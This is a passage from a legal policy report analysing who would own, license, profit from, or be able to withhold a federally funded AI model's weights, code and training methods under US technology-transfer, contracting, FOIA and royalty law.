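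An agency lawyer could reasonably argue either way about whether the act requires agencies to share model weights. The act defines source code as commands written in a programming language, and weights are not commands. But agencies must also share the "artifacts required to develop, build, test, and deploy the code", and a program that runs a model is useless without the weights.

The act's exemptions are narrower than OMB's. It automatically exempts classified code, code developed mainly for national security systems, code from intelligence agencies and anything exempt from disclosure under freedom-of-information law. An agency's chief information officer can also exempt code if another federal law forbids sharing it, as export controls might, or if sharing it would threaten someone's privacy. Congress included no general exemption for public safety. If the act does cover weights, a civilian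 agency with a dangerous but unclassified model would need another ground for refusing access to federal employees at other agencies. Private storage would keep the public out, but every extra person with access would make theft easier. Agencies must briefly justify each exemption in an annual report, and the justifications go on to Congress.

Both sets of rules use a definition of "agency" that excludes government-owned, contractor-operated facilities, so Los Alamos itself would not have to comply. But the Energy Department is an agency, and the SHARE IT Act applies to code produced under an agency contract. It is unclear whether the department would have to share a model that its operating contractor trained.

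### Training data and research reports

Neither 1980 act sets rules for who holds title to datasets. Copyright does not protect facts, though it can protect their selection and arrangement, and outsiders may own copyright in books or images within a training set. Under OMB's memorandum, the data used to develop and test AI may count as a government "data asset", which an agency may have to include in its inventory. The inventory rules come from the OPEN Government Data Act and a 2025 memorandum, which OMB issued in the last days of the Biden administration, according to GovCDOIQ's *OMB M-25-05 Phase 2 Implementation of the Evidence Act*. FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026) reported that agencies faced several deadlines for a public inventory at the end of September 2026.

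Agencies can list a dataset and still restrict access to it for reasons such as privacy, security or intellectual property. OMB warns that models can reveal sensitive details of the data used to build them, so an agency could expose a restricted dataset by publishing a model's weights. OMB also advises agencies to stop vendors from using government data to improve commercial products without express permission.

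Public-access rules apply mainly to publications. In 2022 the White House science office told agencies to make articles from federally funded research free to read on publication, along with the data needed to check the findings. Agencies may limit access to data for legal, privacy or security reasons. Someone might argue that readers need a model's weights to check a paper about it, but only if the project publishes such a paper.

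Reports to funders can become public without being published in a journal. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), written for the Genesis Mission, provides for technical reports to go online through the department's scientific information office, with exceptions that include patentable material and protected data. Recipients may not put classified or export-controlled information in the reports. A carelessly written report could disclose a training recipe even if the weights stayed secure.

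### Freedom-of-information requests

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request agency records without giving a reason. A document generally counts as an agency record if an agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. Courts have not treated all software as a record. In *Gilmore v. Department of Energy* (1998), a federal district court in California rejected a request for videoconferencing software developed at Sandia, a contractor-operated laboratory. It reasoned partly that the software revealed nothing about how the department worked. That reasoning would be harder to apply to model weights used to make official decisions.

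The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, classifies models and code written by or for an agency as likely federal records. Commercial products such as ChatGPT are probably not records unless an agency significantly modifies them. The guidance covers the duty to preserve records, not public access to them, though someone requesting access would surely cite it. It also means that an agency would need authority under an approved records schedule before deleting a model it considered dangerous, and the general schedules do not yet cover training datasets.

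FOIA has nine exemptions, and which ones apply to a model depends heavily on who made it. The first covers properly classified information, and the third covers information that another statute protects, including CRADA results during their protected period. The fourth covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", a phrase that includes companies but not federal agencies. It would therefore protect a company's weights held by the government, but not weights trained by federal employees. The fifth protects some internal deliberations and, in limited cases, the government's own commercial information. FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information. To withhold an unclassified model trained by federal staff, the agency might have to argue that the weights are not a record at all.

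### Inventions the model makes

A capable model could produce new materials, drugs or algorithms worth more than any licence to the model. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as tools, much like laboratory equipment, and tells examiners to reject any application that names one as an inventor. The inventor must be a human who conceived the invention, which requires a "specific, settled idea" of the solution, not just a general goal or research plan. A chemist who asks a model for a better battery material and receives a complete formula may not meet that test, but one who already has a particular compound in mind and uses the model to refine the details probably does.

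The office's 2024 guidance applied a test for joint inventors to people working with AI. The new guidance uses that test only to compare the contributions of several humans. *AI Is Inventing Molecules* (2026), a law journal article, calls the result a "structural trap" because the office has merged the question of who conceived an invention with the question of who may legally be named as its inventor. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, advises inventors to document how they shaped the result through prompts, training data or later refinement. The firm warns that if nobody can show a significant contribution to conception, the invention may arguably belong to the public.

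It is unresolved whether such a result would be a subject invention, but the definition suggests that it would not. Bayh-Dole requires something that is or may be patentable, and Fox Rothschild's *AI-Generated Inventions* explains that an invention conceived entirely by AI may not be patentable because it has no human inventor. An agency could reply that "may be patentable" covers doubtful cases, and that the act also covers inventions first made to work during a funded project. The second argument seems weak, because a person who builds a working version of an AI's invention still did not conceive it.

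If the result falls outside Bayh-Dole, the recipient has no statutory duty to disclose it, and the government gets neither a government-use licence nor march-in rights. The recipient could try to keep the result as a trade secret, subject to any data-rights clause. To patent it, the recipient would have to name a human inventor, which would bring the invention back under the act. The patent office generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so recipients will be tempted to name someone. An agency funding a project whose AI does much of the research should require reports of all significant results, patentable or not.

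### Which parts the 1980 laws reach

The table leaves aside Stevenson-Wydler's general policy of trying to transfer technology, which could apply to almost anything in it.

| Part of the project | Reach of the 1980 laws' invention rules | What else controls its use |
|---|---|---|
| Patentable training method or architecture | Direct | Patent licences and CRADA terms |
| Source code | Only any patentable method it carries out | Data-rights clauses, copyright if contractor staff wrote it, and sharing rules |
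| Weights | Probably none | Data-rights clauses, CRADA terms, trade secrecy and OMB's memorandum |
| Training data | None | Data-rights clauses, outsiders' copyrights and inventory rules |
| Unwritten know-how | None | Employment and consulting agreements |
| Invention a human conceived with the model's help | Direct | Patent licences and CRADA terms |
| Invention the model conceived alone | Probably none | Data-rights clauses and trade secrecy |

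## Who would own the models under each way of organising the project?

Suppose the government pays for a large training run that produces a set of weights, a patentable training method, and the code the engineers wrote for the run. These can end up with different owners, depending mainly on who employs the engineers and what kind of agreement the government signed with that employer. Because it is unsettled whether weights can be copyrighted, "owning" them here means holding the files and having the right, usually under a contract, to decide who may copy them.

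### Title starts with the inventor

Under American patent law, an invention belongs first to the person who made it, even if an employer or the government paid for the work. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (2011), usually called *Stanford v. Roche*. The outcome depended on two forms that one researcher signed.

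When Mark Holodniy joined Stanford as a research fellow, he "agree[d] to assign" his inventions to the university. His supervisor then arranged for him to visit Cetus, a small California company, to learn a technique for copying DNA. Cetus would not admit him until he signed a form saying that he "do[es] hereby assign" to the company whatever he invented because of the visit. Over nine months he and Cetus staff devised a way to measure HIV in blood. Stanford tested and patented the method. Roche bought the relevant part of Cetus and sold test kits, and Stanford sued Roche in 2005.

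The appeals court read Stanford's form as a promise to transfer rights later and Cetus's form as an immediate transfer, so Cetus's claim came first. Stanford replied that federal money had paid for some of the research and that the Bayh-Dole Act had therefore given the university title automatically. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, because the act lets a funding recipient "retain" title, which it can do only if it already has title. Justice Breyer, dissenting, asked why the public should have to pay twice for the same invention.

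The ruling affects the government as well as universities. If an employee has already signed an invention over in full to another company, it is not the recipient's invention, so the government gets neither a government-use licence nor march-in rights under the act. The majority thought this would seldom happen, because institutions generally make their staff sign assignments. A state AI project would face a greater risk than most, since it would probably borrow engineers from AI companies. An engineer on loan might still be bound by a "hereby assign" clause in an agreement with their company, which could then own a training method the engineer invented on a government supercomputer. The project would have to check those agreements before anyone started work.

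Code carries less of this risk, because copyright law normally treats the employer as the author of what its staff write on the job.

### Federal employees

If federal employees carried out the training run, the method would belong to the government. An executive order gives the government "the entire right, title and interest" in inventions by employees hired to do research, as Breyer noted in his dissent. In *Heinemann v. United States* (1986), an inventor complained that the government had taken his property, but the Federal Circuit upheld the order and held that the invention had never belonged to him.

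The agency would also hold the only copies of the code and weights. It would have no US copyright in either, but no private party would have a competing claim.

Ownership can be split between the agency and a partner if a federal researcher invents the method together with someone from a university or company. The patent statute, reprinted by the Federal Laboratory Consortium, lets the agency license or transfer its share to the partner if that would speed up development. The agency can also acquire the partner's share if the partner agrees.

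### A contractor-operated laboratory

At a contractor-operated laboratory, the patent and the files normally go to different owners. The Department of Energy's *Subpart 970.27* sets out which patent terms each kind of operating contractor receives. A university or other nonprofit can choose to take title to its inventions under Bayh-Dole. A large company generally gets the same choice through a class waiver, in which the department gives up its claim for a whole category of contractors or inventions. Except in nuclear weapons and naval reactor work, which follow different rules, the operating contractor would therefore usually own any patent on the training method. It may own the patent only temporarily, because the department generally awards these contracts for five years, with possible renewal, and the contract also governs the transfer of patent rights to the next contractor.

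The code and weights belong to the government. Under the Department of Energy's *Rights in data-technology transfer* (2024), a standard clause in these contracts, the government owns all technical data and software that the contractor first produces in the work, and it can order delivery at any time. Weights should count as either technical data or software. Once the contractor has met its obligations to supply data, it may also use this material for its own private purposes, subject to the contract's security and patent terms. A university that ran the laboratory might therefore be able to use an unclassified government model in its own research.

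The contractor can also ask to claim copyright in the code so that it can sell licences. It must plan to commercialise the code within five years, unless it can justify a longer period. The department's patent counsel tries to answer the request within 60 days. The department withholds permission if release would harm national security, American industrial competitiveness or its own programmes. The clause limits the security ground to classified information, sensitive nuclear information and material under nuclear-related export controls. If officials worried that an unclassified model could help hackers, they would have to rely on another ground, such as harm to the department's programmes.

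A contractor could not use this copyright to keep the code out of use. If the contractor stopped commercialising the code, the government would gain the right to distribute copies to the public. The department could also require the contractor to license the code to others if neither the contractor nor its licensees were actively trying to commercialise it.

Open-source release is easier still. The contractor must notify any department programme that paid for a substantial part of the software, unless the programme has already given blanket approval. If the programme neither consents nor objects within two weeks, the contractor may claim copyright and publish the code, so the project's codebase could become public because someone overlooked an email. If the programme objects, patent counsel can still approve the release. The open-source provisions do not repeat the list of security grounds,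 although classification and export-control laws would still apply.

The weights could follow by the same route only if they count as "computer software". The clause defines software as instructions or rules that cause a computer to perform an operation, together with the algorithms, formulae and related material needed to create the program. A laboratory's lawyers could plausibly argue that weights fit that definition, so a cautious programme would state its objection in writing before the training run began.

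If the contractor has no permission to claim copyright in the code, the clause lets the department direct the contractor to claim the copyright anyway and transfer it to the government. The government lacks this advantage with its own employees.

### A large AI company under an ordinary contract

Bayh-Dole itself gives large companies no right to elect title. Their position comes from two presidential documents. Reagan's memorandum *Government Patent Policy* (1983) extended the treatment of small firms to them. Executive Order 12591, published by the Reagan Library (1987), then told agencies to promote commercialisation by granting patent title to all contractors, "regardless of size", in exchange for free government use.

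The 1983 memorandum also let agencies waive the government's rights against large companies, for example to obtain "a uniquely or highly qualified performer". They could also do so when the company contributed substantial money, facilities or equipment. A leading AI developer could argue for a waiver on both grounds. But the patent statute now requires the government-use licence and march-in rights in every funding agreement, including those with large companies, so an agency could not waive them in an ordinary contract.

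At most civilian agencies, the company would own the training method. The general procurement rules, in the version published as the Department of Energy's *Part 27* (2026), make contractor ownership the default but let the Defense Department, the Energy Department and NASA use their own procedures for large companies.

The Energy Department's default is the reverse. Under its *Subpart 927.3—Patent Rights Under Government Contracts*, the department takes title to inventions that large companies make under its contracts. The rule rests on two statutes, 42 U.S.C. 2182 for atomic energy and 42 U.S.C. 5908 for other energy research. Reagan's policy could not override them because it applied only as far as the law allowed. The company normally keeps a free, non-exclusive licence, but the department can revoke or narrow it if that is necessary to get the invention into use through an exclusive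 licence to someone else.

This rule does not apply to small businesses or nonprofits, because Bayh-Dole expressly overrides both energy statutes for them. A start-up could therefore keep ownership of a training method that the department would take from a large developer doing the same work.

The department can waive its title when it signs the contract or after the company reports a particular invention. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the Secretary of Energy must find that a waiver would best serve the United States and the general public, and the department must keep a public record of its decisions. The law's aims include making the programme's benefits widely available "in the shortest practicable time" and promoting commercial use. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives cost-shared contracts as an example of where an advance waiver might be appropriate.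 This would help a company that supplied its own computing. According to the eCFR, anyone with a direct and substantial interest in a department programme can also request a class waiver, so AI companies could seek one that covered them all.

In weapons and other classified programmes, the Department of Energy may restrict waivers to particular fields of use or attach security conditions. Elsewhere, the statutory objectives for waivers favour giving up title whenever that would help bring an invention to market. Congress wrote them to get new energy technology into use, but a company could cite them just as easily for a general-purpose AI model.

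Code and weights follow the data-rights terms instead. The standard civilian clause gives the government unlimited rights but not ownership, so the company would normally keep its own copy of the model and could use it for other customers unless the contract said otherwise. But the company would generally need the contracting officer's permission to claim copyright in the code.

Executive Order 12591 directed agencies to help develop a uniform policy that would let contractors keep rights in software in return for free government use. The current civilian default still gives the government much more than free use.

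### A university or nonprofit under a grant

A university that invented the training method with grant money could elect title to it, but the patent would normally make the method public. To keep the method secret, the university would have to decline title, and the agency could then take title itself.

Unlike companies, nonprofits need the agency's approval to transfer ownership of a subject invention in the United States, unless the new owner is an organisation that manages inventions as one of its main functions. A university spin-out would therefore usually receive a licence to the method, and the university would keep the patent.

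The government's rights also depend on the kind of award. The patent statute bars agencies from claiming any rights in inventions made under scholarships, fellowships and training grants awarded mainly for education. If a doctoral student devised the method and such a fellowship was their only federal support, the government would not even get a licence to use it.

Bayh-Dole does not settle who owns the code or weights. By default, the university would keep both, since it would employ the programmers and hold the files. But the grant could give the agency rights in them, and the university's agreements with its staff and students could also affect ownership.

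### An other transaction agreement

Other transaction agreements are federal agreements that are not standard contracts, grants or cooperative agreements, so Bayh-Dole's rules on title, government use and march-in rights do not automatically apply to them. The parties can copy those rules into the agreement, weaken them or leave them out, but the agency must still obey any other statute that governs its patent rights.

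The same training run could therefore lead to almost any division of ownership. A company might keep the method, code and weights and give the agency only an account for using the model, or the agency might demand ownership of everything. The outcome would depend largely on who paid for the computing and how many other developers could do the work. A company that covered most of the cost would probably refuse to hand over the weights.

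The agency could also use this freedom to write terms better suited to a model than the standard clauses. For example, it could specify where the company stores the weights and require both sides to approve any release. The Energy Department has drafted agreements of this kind for the Genesis Mission.

### The results compared

The table assumes that the staff have signed valid assignments and that nothing in the model existed before the government began paying.

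| Arrangement | Training method | Codebase | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees | Government | Agency holds the files, without US copyright | Agency holds the files |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | Usually the operating contractor | Government, but the contractor may get permission to license or publish it | Government, under the operating contract |
| Large AI company, ordinary contract with most civilian agencies | Company | Company keeps a copy; government has unlimited rights | Same as the code, though the agency needs a delivery term to be sure of a copy |
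| Large AI company, ordinary contract with the Energy Department | Government, unless it grants a waiver | Depends on the contract's data-rights terms, usually as above | Same as the code |
| University or nonprofit, grant | University or nonprofit, if it elects title | University or nonprofit, subject to the grant's terms | Same as the code |
| Other transaction agreement | Negotiable | Negotiable | Negotiable |

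A project could combine several of these arrangements. If an operating contractor hired a large AI company to do the training, the subcontract would have its own patent and data terms. Federal policy forbids the operating contractor from using its power over subcontracts to obtain the AI company's inventions for itself.

### When the project starts from a company's model

A government project might build on intellectual property that the parties already own, which lawyers call background intellectual property. A company that joins the project usually keeps what it owns. A training method that the company conceived and made to work before the project is not a subject invention, so the funding agreement gives the government no title to it.

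An idea that a company had before the project still counts as a subject invention if the company first makes it work during the project. AI developers may have ideas that they have never been able to afford to test at full scale. If a company first tested one at full scale in a government training run, it and the government could disagree over whether its earlier small experiments had already shown that the method worked. A company would be wise to document those experiments before signing the agreement.

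Agencies rarely demand rights in older inventions. The head of the agency must personally approve, and justify in a signed statement, any contract term that could force a small business or nonprofit to license such inventions to third parties. Before using the term, the agency head must also find, after an opportunity for a hearing, that others need the older invention to use the results of the project. The Department of Energy normally leaves such terms out of its contracts but can include them if it wants greater assurance that the results will reach the market.

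Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, if the government, or a contractor acting with its consent, infringes a patent, the owner can only sue the government for money and cannot get an injunction against either. An agency could therefore train a model with a company's patented method and pay for it later. The Department of Energy also requires each operating contractor to grant a "facilities license" covering inventions used in the facility, even if they are older than the contract. An AI company that agreed to run a national laboratory would have to consider which of its methods to use there. Neither rule would give the government a copy of the company's weights.

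Ownership is harder to settle if the project takes a company's finished model and trains it further on government data. The Department of Energy's version of the procurement rules lets a company withhold software it developed at its own expense and deliver a description of what the software does instead. If the contract requires the software itself, the government's minimum rights let it run and adapt the software on the computers for which the software was acquired, but not disclose it outside the government, except to its support contractors. An agency can negotiate broader rights, preferably before it becomes dependent on the model.

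The government would normally have unlimited rights in the new weights, since the company first produced them under the contract. But "minor modifications" of privately developed software and data are an exception, and the rules do not specify how much a model has to change before the modification stops being minor. Further training can alter nearly every weight in a model while leaving most of its abilities as they were. The company could reasonably call this a minor change, and the agency could reasonably reply that it had paid for the new abilities.

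Even if the agency won that argument, it would have trouble separating its work from the company's. Further training mixes old and new learning together in the model's numbers, whereas programmers who add government code to a commercial program can usually identify and remove the commercial part. Engineers can sometimes store the new learning in a separate file, called an adapter, which the government could own outright, but an adapter is useless without the original model.

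A company that supplied the base model could therefore in effect block the government from publishing its version, unless it had agreed otherwise. To avoid this, the agency could train its own base model, buy the right to redistribute the company's, or start from an open-weight model whose licence permits redistribution.

### Who could release the model

The government has the most control when federal employees train the model from scratch. No company holds the weights or has a contractual right to them, so the agency decides whether anyone else gets a copy, subject to the federal sharing rules.

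At a contractor-operated laboratory, the government still owns the weights, but it has to be more alert. The operating contractor can license its patent on the training method and may be able to publish the code unless the funding programme objects in time. If the weights count as software under the open-source provisions, the agency's control over them could also weaken.

An ordinary contract with a large company could leave either side able to put the model's weights online without the other's consent, unless its terms or a security law prevented this. The company would have the files, and the agency would have the right to publish any copy it received. For a dangerous model, this is worse than giving the decision to one responsible owner, because a mistake by either side would be enough to make the weights public.

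A university grant leaves decisions about the model largely to the university. The government could use the patented method, but Bayh-Dole would not let the government stop the university from publishing the weights. An other transaction agreement could give these decisions to the government or the company, and a company that supplied both the base model and most of the money would probably insist on making them.

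## Who would gain from licensing or spinning out a model?

People who advise an agency on whether to license a model could earn a great deal from the license, though the agency itself may earn little. Researchers could collect royalties or shares in a new company, an operating contractor could enlarge its laboratory, and an AI company could get a product to sell. How much each gained would depend on royalty rules that Congress wrote with ordinary patents in mind.

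### Federal inventors and their laboratories

The U.S. Code's *Distribution of royalties received by Federal agencies* (2024) sets federal employees' share of royalties. Each year the agency pays the inventor, or the coinventors together, the first $2,000 that a licensed invention earns and at least 15 per cent of the rest. No one may receive more than $150,000 a year unless the President approves a larger award. Congress last raised the cap in 1996, from $100,000. Payments continue after an inventor leaves, so a researcher who moved to an AI company would keep earning from the old laboratory's patents.

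At the minimum rate, a sole inventor reaches the cap once the invention brings in about $990,000 a year. The inventor of a training method that earned $1 billion a year would receive no more than that cap. Royalties therefore give federal researchers a reason to want a licence but hardly any reason to prefer a huge one to a modest one.

Many of the people who build a model would not qualify as inventors. An engineer who cleaned the training data or kept the computers running may have contributed nothing patentable. The agency can pay such staff an incentive from the royalties if they substantially increased the invention's technical value, but it does not have to.

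The agency's laboratories keep the rest, up to a threshold, and most of that money must go to the laboratory where the invention occurred. They can spend it on research, training, licensing costs and staff rewards. Any money they have not committed within two fiscal years after the year they received it goes to the Treasury. A laboratory director could therefore see a licence as a way to fund research without asking Congress for the money.

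The agency can use this royalty money, like the cash awards programme, to reward work with no commercial use, including classified work. But if it withheld a model, the royalties for the model team's bonus would have to come from another invention.

### Operating contractors

Inventors at a contractor-operated laboratory could earn much more from royalties. The U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights* requires a nonprofit contractor to share royalties with inventors but does not set a percentage or a cap. Under the Energy Department's standard clause, *Technology transfer mission*, the contractor writes a royalty-sharing policy and the contracting officer approves it.

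The contractor cannot keep licence income as profit. After paying inventors and expenses, it must spend the rest at the laboratory on research, development, technology transfer and education. It must submit a spending plan each year and account for the money afterwards. If it loses the operating contract, it must transfer the laboratory's patents to its successor or the government, along with any shares it holds in outside companies. The contracting officer can also make it hand over unspent income.

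The contractor's gains are mostly indirect. Licence income makes the laboratory larger and more prestigious, and the contracting officer considers technology transfer in the annual appraisal. At many Energy Department laboratories, the appraisal affects the contractor's fee and its prospects of a contract extension. Technology transfer is only one of many things the department grades, so a conventional laboratory could refuse one licence with little effect on its appraisal. A laboratory whose main product was an AGI model would have far less to offer besides that model.

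The contractor also risks little of its own money, because the government generally reimburses the cost of patenting, marketing and licensing. Licensees must normally agree to cover damages if a product derived from the work injures someone or harms property, unless the contractor was negligent. An operating contractor could thus benefit from a licensed model's success while the licensee bore most of the liability for physical harm.

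Some contractors pay for licensing work themselves. *Contract clause* lets an eligible nonprofit or small business propose this, and the parties can then agree on separate terms for public notice, liability and income. The conflict-of-interest and national security provisions still apply, as do the statutory rules on royalties for nonprofits.

### What would happen to $10 billion?

Suppose a contractor-operated laboratory has an annual budget of $4 billion and earns $10 billion in patent royalties in one year, after expenses and payments to inventors. The laboratory keeps the first $200 million, which is 5 per cent of its budget. The Treasury gets 15 per cent of the remaining $9.8 billion ($1.47 billion), and the laboratory keeps the other 85 per cent ($8.33 billion). The laboratory therefore has $8.53 billion in royalties to spend, more than twice its annual budget.

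Until Congress changed the formula in 2011, the Treasury would have received much more, because it took 75 per cent of the excess. It still takes that share from government-operated laboratories, but their threshold is 5 per cent of the whole agency's budget.

| Who earns the $10 billion | Threshold | Treasury receives | Laboratories keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor-operated laboratory with a $4 billion budget | $200 million | $1.47 billion | $8.53 billion |
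| The same laboratory before the 2011 change | $200 million | $7.35 billion | $2.65 billion |
| Government-operated laboratory in an agency with a $4 billion budget | $200 million | $7.35 billion | $2.65 billion |
| Government-operated laboratory in an agency with a $50 billion budget | $2.5 billion | $5.625 billion | $4.375 billion |

When a patent earns a few million dollars, the contractor formula returns the money to research, but with $8.53 billion the laboratory could pay for its next large training run without an appropriation. Congress would lose some of the influence it has through the budget, although the department could still insist that the spending serve the laboratory's mission. The laboratory would also come to depend on its licensees, who would expect better models in return for further payments.

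The contrast between federal and contractor inventors would be just as sharp. If a hundred federal coinventors all reached the cap, they would receive $15 million in total. If a contractor's policy gave its inventors 15 per cent of $10 billion, they would receive $1.5 billion, subject only to the contracting officer's approval.

These formulas apply to income from inventions, so they probably do not cover a licence to model weights. Under the Energy Department's clause, the Treasury receives its 15 per cent only from patent licensing, and the laboratory keeps other technology transfer income. If the contractor charged $10 billion for weights and code, the Treasury might receive nothing under the formula. A contractor that sold patents and weights together would have an incentive to attribute most of the price to the weights.

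Fees for hosted access are harder to classify. The clause counts opening laboratory facilities to outside users as technology transfer but does not mention running a commercial online service. A government-operated laboratory would probably keep none of these fees, because agencies must generally pay the money they receive into the Treasury unless a law lets them keep it. Such a laboratory might prefer to license a patented method, which would bring it research money, even if hosted access were safer.

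### Researchers who start or join a company

The $150,000 limit on royalties doesn't apply to shares in a company, so a researcher at a government-operated laboratory could gain far more from a successful spin-out than from royalties. The founders would want an exclusive licence, since investors would pay less for a company whose rivals could use the same method. If the operating contractor took shares in the spin-out as part of the deal, it would also have a reason to refuse to license the method to those rivals.

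A researcher could also join an existing AI company, which needs no licence from the laboratory to benefit from what its new employee knows. Withholding the weights would do little to reduce this opportunity, and might make the staff more valuable to companies that could not get the model any other way.

### AI companies working for the project

A company that helped build a government model would want deployment rights, meaning permission to use the model in its own products or sell access to other customers. It might also want to bar the government from using the model in certain ways. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes growing tension in late 2025 between the Defense Department and AI developers over intellectual property and permitted uses, followed by a dispute with Anthropic over agreed contract terms.

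Even without deployment rights, the company could learn a lot at public expense. Its engineers would find out which training methods worked and which failed at a scale their employer had never tried, and they would still know this if a contract made the company delete its files. This knowledge could be especially valuable to a company trying to automate its own research. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of Anthropic's share-offering document in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and it warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed.

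Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 also gave it duties to many more investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Trustees with no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board, while the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters.

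This structure lets directors turn down a profitable use of a government model, but it sets no rule for when they should. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide what counts as a public benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when that benefit became costly. She also wondered whether competition from permissive Chinese models would lead American companies to reconsider their safeguards.

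Directors of a conventional company also have broad discretion. They could refuse to sell access to a dangerous model, but they would have to justify the refusal as protecting the company's long-term value to shareholders. Harm the model might do to anyone else would count only if it affected that value.

Anthropic's finances show how much a company might want deployment rights. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal nearly twelve years of revenue, so the company needs to keep growing. But it had about $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of the year. It could afford to refuse a government contract without commercial rights, so the government might have to offer some to attract it.

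### The government's own share

In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that the government take a share of universities' income from patents on federally funded research. Axios' *Lutnick says U.S. should take a chunk of universities' patent revenue* (2025) grouped the idea with the government's stake in Intel and its cut of Nvidia's chip sales in China. Zhang (2025) reports in *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* that Lutnick wanted half of the profits and suggested the money would pay for Social Security. University patents could not plausibly fund the program. Chan and Tierney (2026) note in *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal* that royalties often barely cover a university's patenting and licensing costs, though they think a well-designed federal share could work.

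The Commerce Department soon began to act on the idea. On 24 September its standards agency, NIST, issued a funding notice under which recipients might have to pay royalties or otherwise share revenue (Physics Today, *FYI science policy briefs*, 2025). Universities were still worried about the proposal and the NIST terms in February 2026 (Ritti, 2026, *Royalty share proposal, NIST language rattle universities, research institutions*). Bayh-Dole gives the government no claim to royalties, so Chan and Tierney expect a general share to require either legislation or new conditions in future grants.

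A related idea, that Washington should run federal research like a venture fund, was still circulating in October 2026, when Allen (2026) attacked it in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*. New York City has tried its own version, awarding New York University $29.2 million towards a quantum laboratory under a revenue-sharing arrangement, as Custer (2026) reported in *Mamdani Unveils New Model for Tech Transfer*.

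The main objection is that a government share would discourage licensing. The Bayh-Dole Coalition (2025), which campaigns to protect the act, replied to Lutnick that Congress had already considered the idea and dropped it after federal agencies concluded that it would deter companies from commercialising inventions. Mondaq's *Potential impacts on startups from the federal government seeking patent royalties* adds that each new claim on future royalties makes negotiations more expensive and reduces the number of willing investors. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that the government already collects twenty times as much in tax from university research parks as it would from half of university royalties.

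Chan and Tierney answer that the government could offer something in exchange, such as help with patent lawsuits, and reinvest part of its share in the same field of research.

The objection is weaker for a finished model than for an untested drug. Because of the government's cut, companies that already wanted the model would probably offer the laboratory less for the licence, but they would still have a product worth selling.

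With a dangerous model, the greater concern is that a revenue share would give the government a reason to approve release. The Commerce Department also administers export controls on many commercial technologies. If it collected half of a model's $10 billion annual income, restricting the model could cost it up to $5 billion a year. Officials might still restrict it, but they would have to justify the lost revenue to colleagues who had planned to spend it.

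### Conflict-of-interest rules and later employment

Strict rules govern some of these interests. *Technology transfer mission* requires each operating contractor to write conflict-of-interest procedures and get the contracting officer's approval for them. Employees may not negotiate, approve or carry out work under a CRADA with a company in which they or a close relative have a financial interest. The ban also applies if an employee has received gifts from the company or is discussing a job with anyone who has a financial interest in it.

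Employees with a substantial role must certify that they have no such conflict. The contracting officer can make an exception for an interest too small to affect the employee's integrity.

As another check, the contracting officer must approve exclusive licences to recent staff and to the contractor's affiliates. The contractor must also notify the department before an employee evaluates a proposal from one of the laboratory's licensees, or from a company in which the employee has a stake.

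Two criminal statutes in the Federal Laboratory Consortium's compilation prohibit federal employees from taking part in official matters that affect their own finances and from accepting outside pay for government work. The first also covers matters that affect the finances of a company with which an employee is negotiating for a job. Another criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 207, permanently bars former federal employees from representing anyone else before the government on a specific matter they worked on personally and substantially.

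None of these laws stops a researcher from joining an AI company. A federal scientist who had helped to choose a licensee could usually work in its research division, but could not argue its case to the government. Operating contractors' employees are generally outside the criminal statutes, and the two-year rule in the Energy Department's clause limits former staff's access to exclusive licences, not the jobs they can take.

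The rules also cover personal conflicts of interest better than institutional ones. The Energy Department's clause covers organisational conflicts, but its examples mostly concern interference with government programmes and dealings with connected companies. A laboratory that played down a model's dangers because it wanted $8.53 billion for research might not break any of the specific rules.

### Who would want to keep the model in?

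An AI company working on the project might oppose release as strongly as its competitors supported it. If the government licensed the model to a rival, that rival would compete with the company without having paid most of the cost of training. Open weights would be worse for the company, because anyone could use the model to compete with it. The company would therefore prefer an exclusive licence for itself, or no licence if it already had a product nearly as good.

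A rival company refused a licence could complain to an ombudsman, whom each operating contractor must appoint to handle outsiders' complaints about partnerships and licensing. The ombudsman must report these complaints to the department every quarter, but cannot order the contractor to grant a licence.

Potential licensees may also have doubts, because a company that agreed to cover all damages for injuries or property loss would find the risk of a general-purpose model much harder to calculate than that of a new battery. A small firm might be unable to insure itself, which would leave the largest companies as the only realistic applicants.

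Agency officials could lose from release too. They would share the blame if a licensed model helped someone carry out an attack, and a rival government might steal the weights from a licensee. Unlike inventors and laboratories, they would receive no royalties.

A commercial objection to release could easily sound like a safety warning. The company that built the model might argue that the weights were too dangerous for anyone else to hold, while continuing to sell access to the model. It could be right about the danger, but officials would need evidence from evaluators with no stake in the company or its rivals.

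## Can a model lawfully be withheld, and could anyone force its release?

A federal agency could usually keep a state-built model to itself, because no outsider has a general right to a licence. It would have more difficulty stopping others from using the project's inventions. Once a university or contractor owns a funded invention, the technology transfer laws let the government force the owner to share it, but not to stop using it. These powers cover only inventions, so the agency would have to control the model's weights through contracts and its own security.

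### Taking title away from the funding recipient

A small business or nonprofit can normally elect title to what it invents with federal money. Section 202 of the patent statute, in the U.S. Code, lets a funding agreement depart from this rule in four situations:

- The recipient has no place of business in the United States, is located abroad, or is under a foreign government's control.
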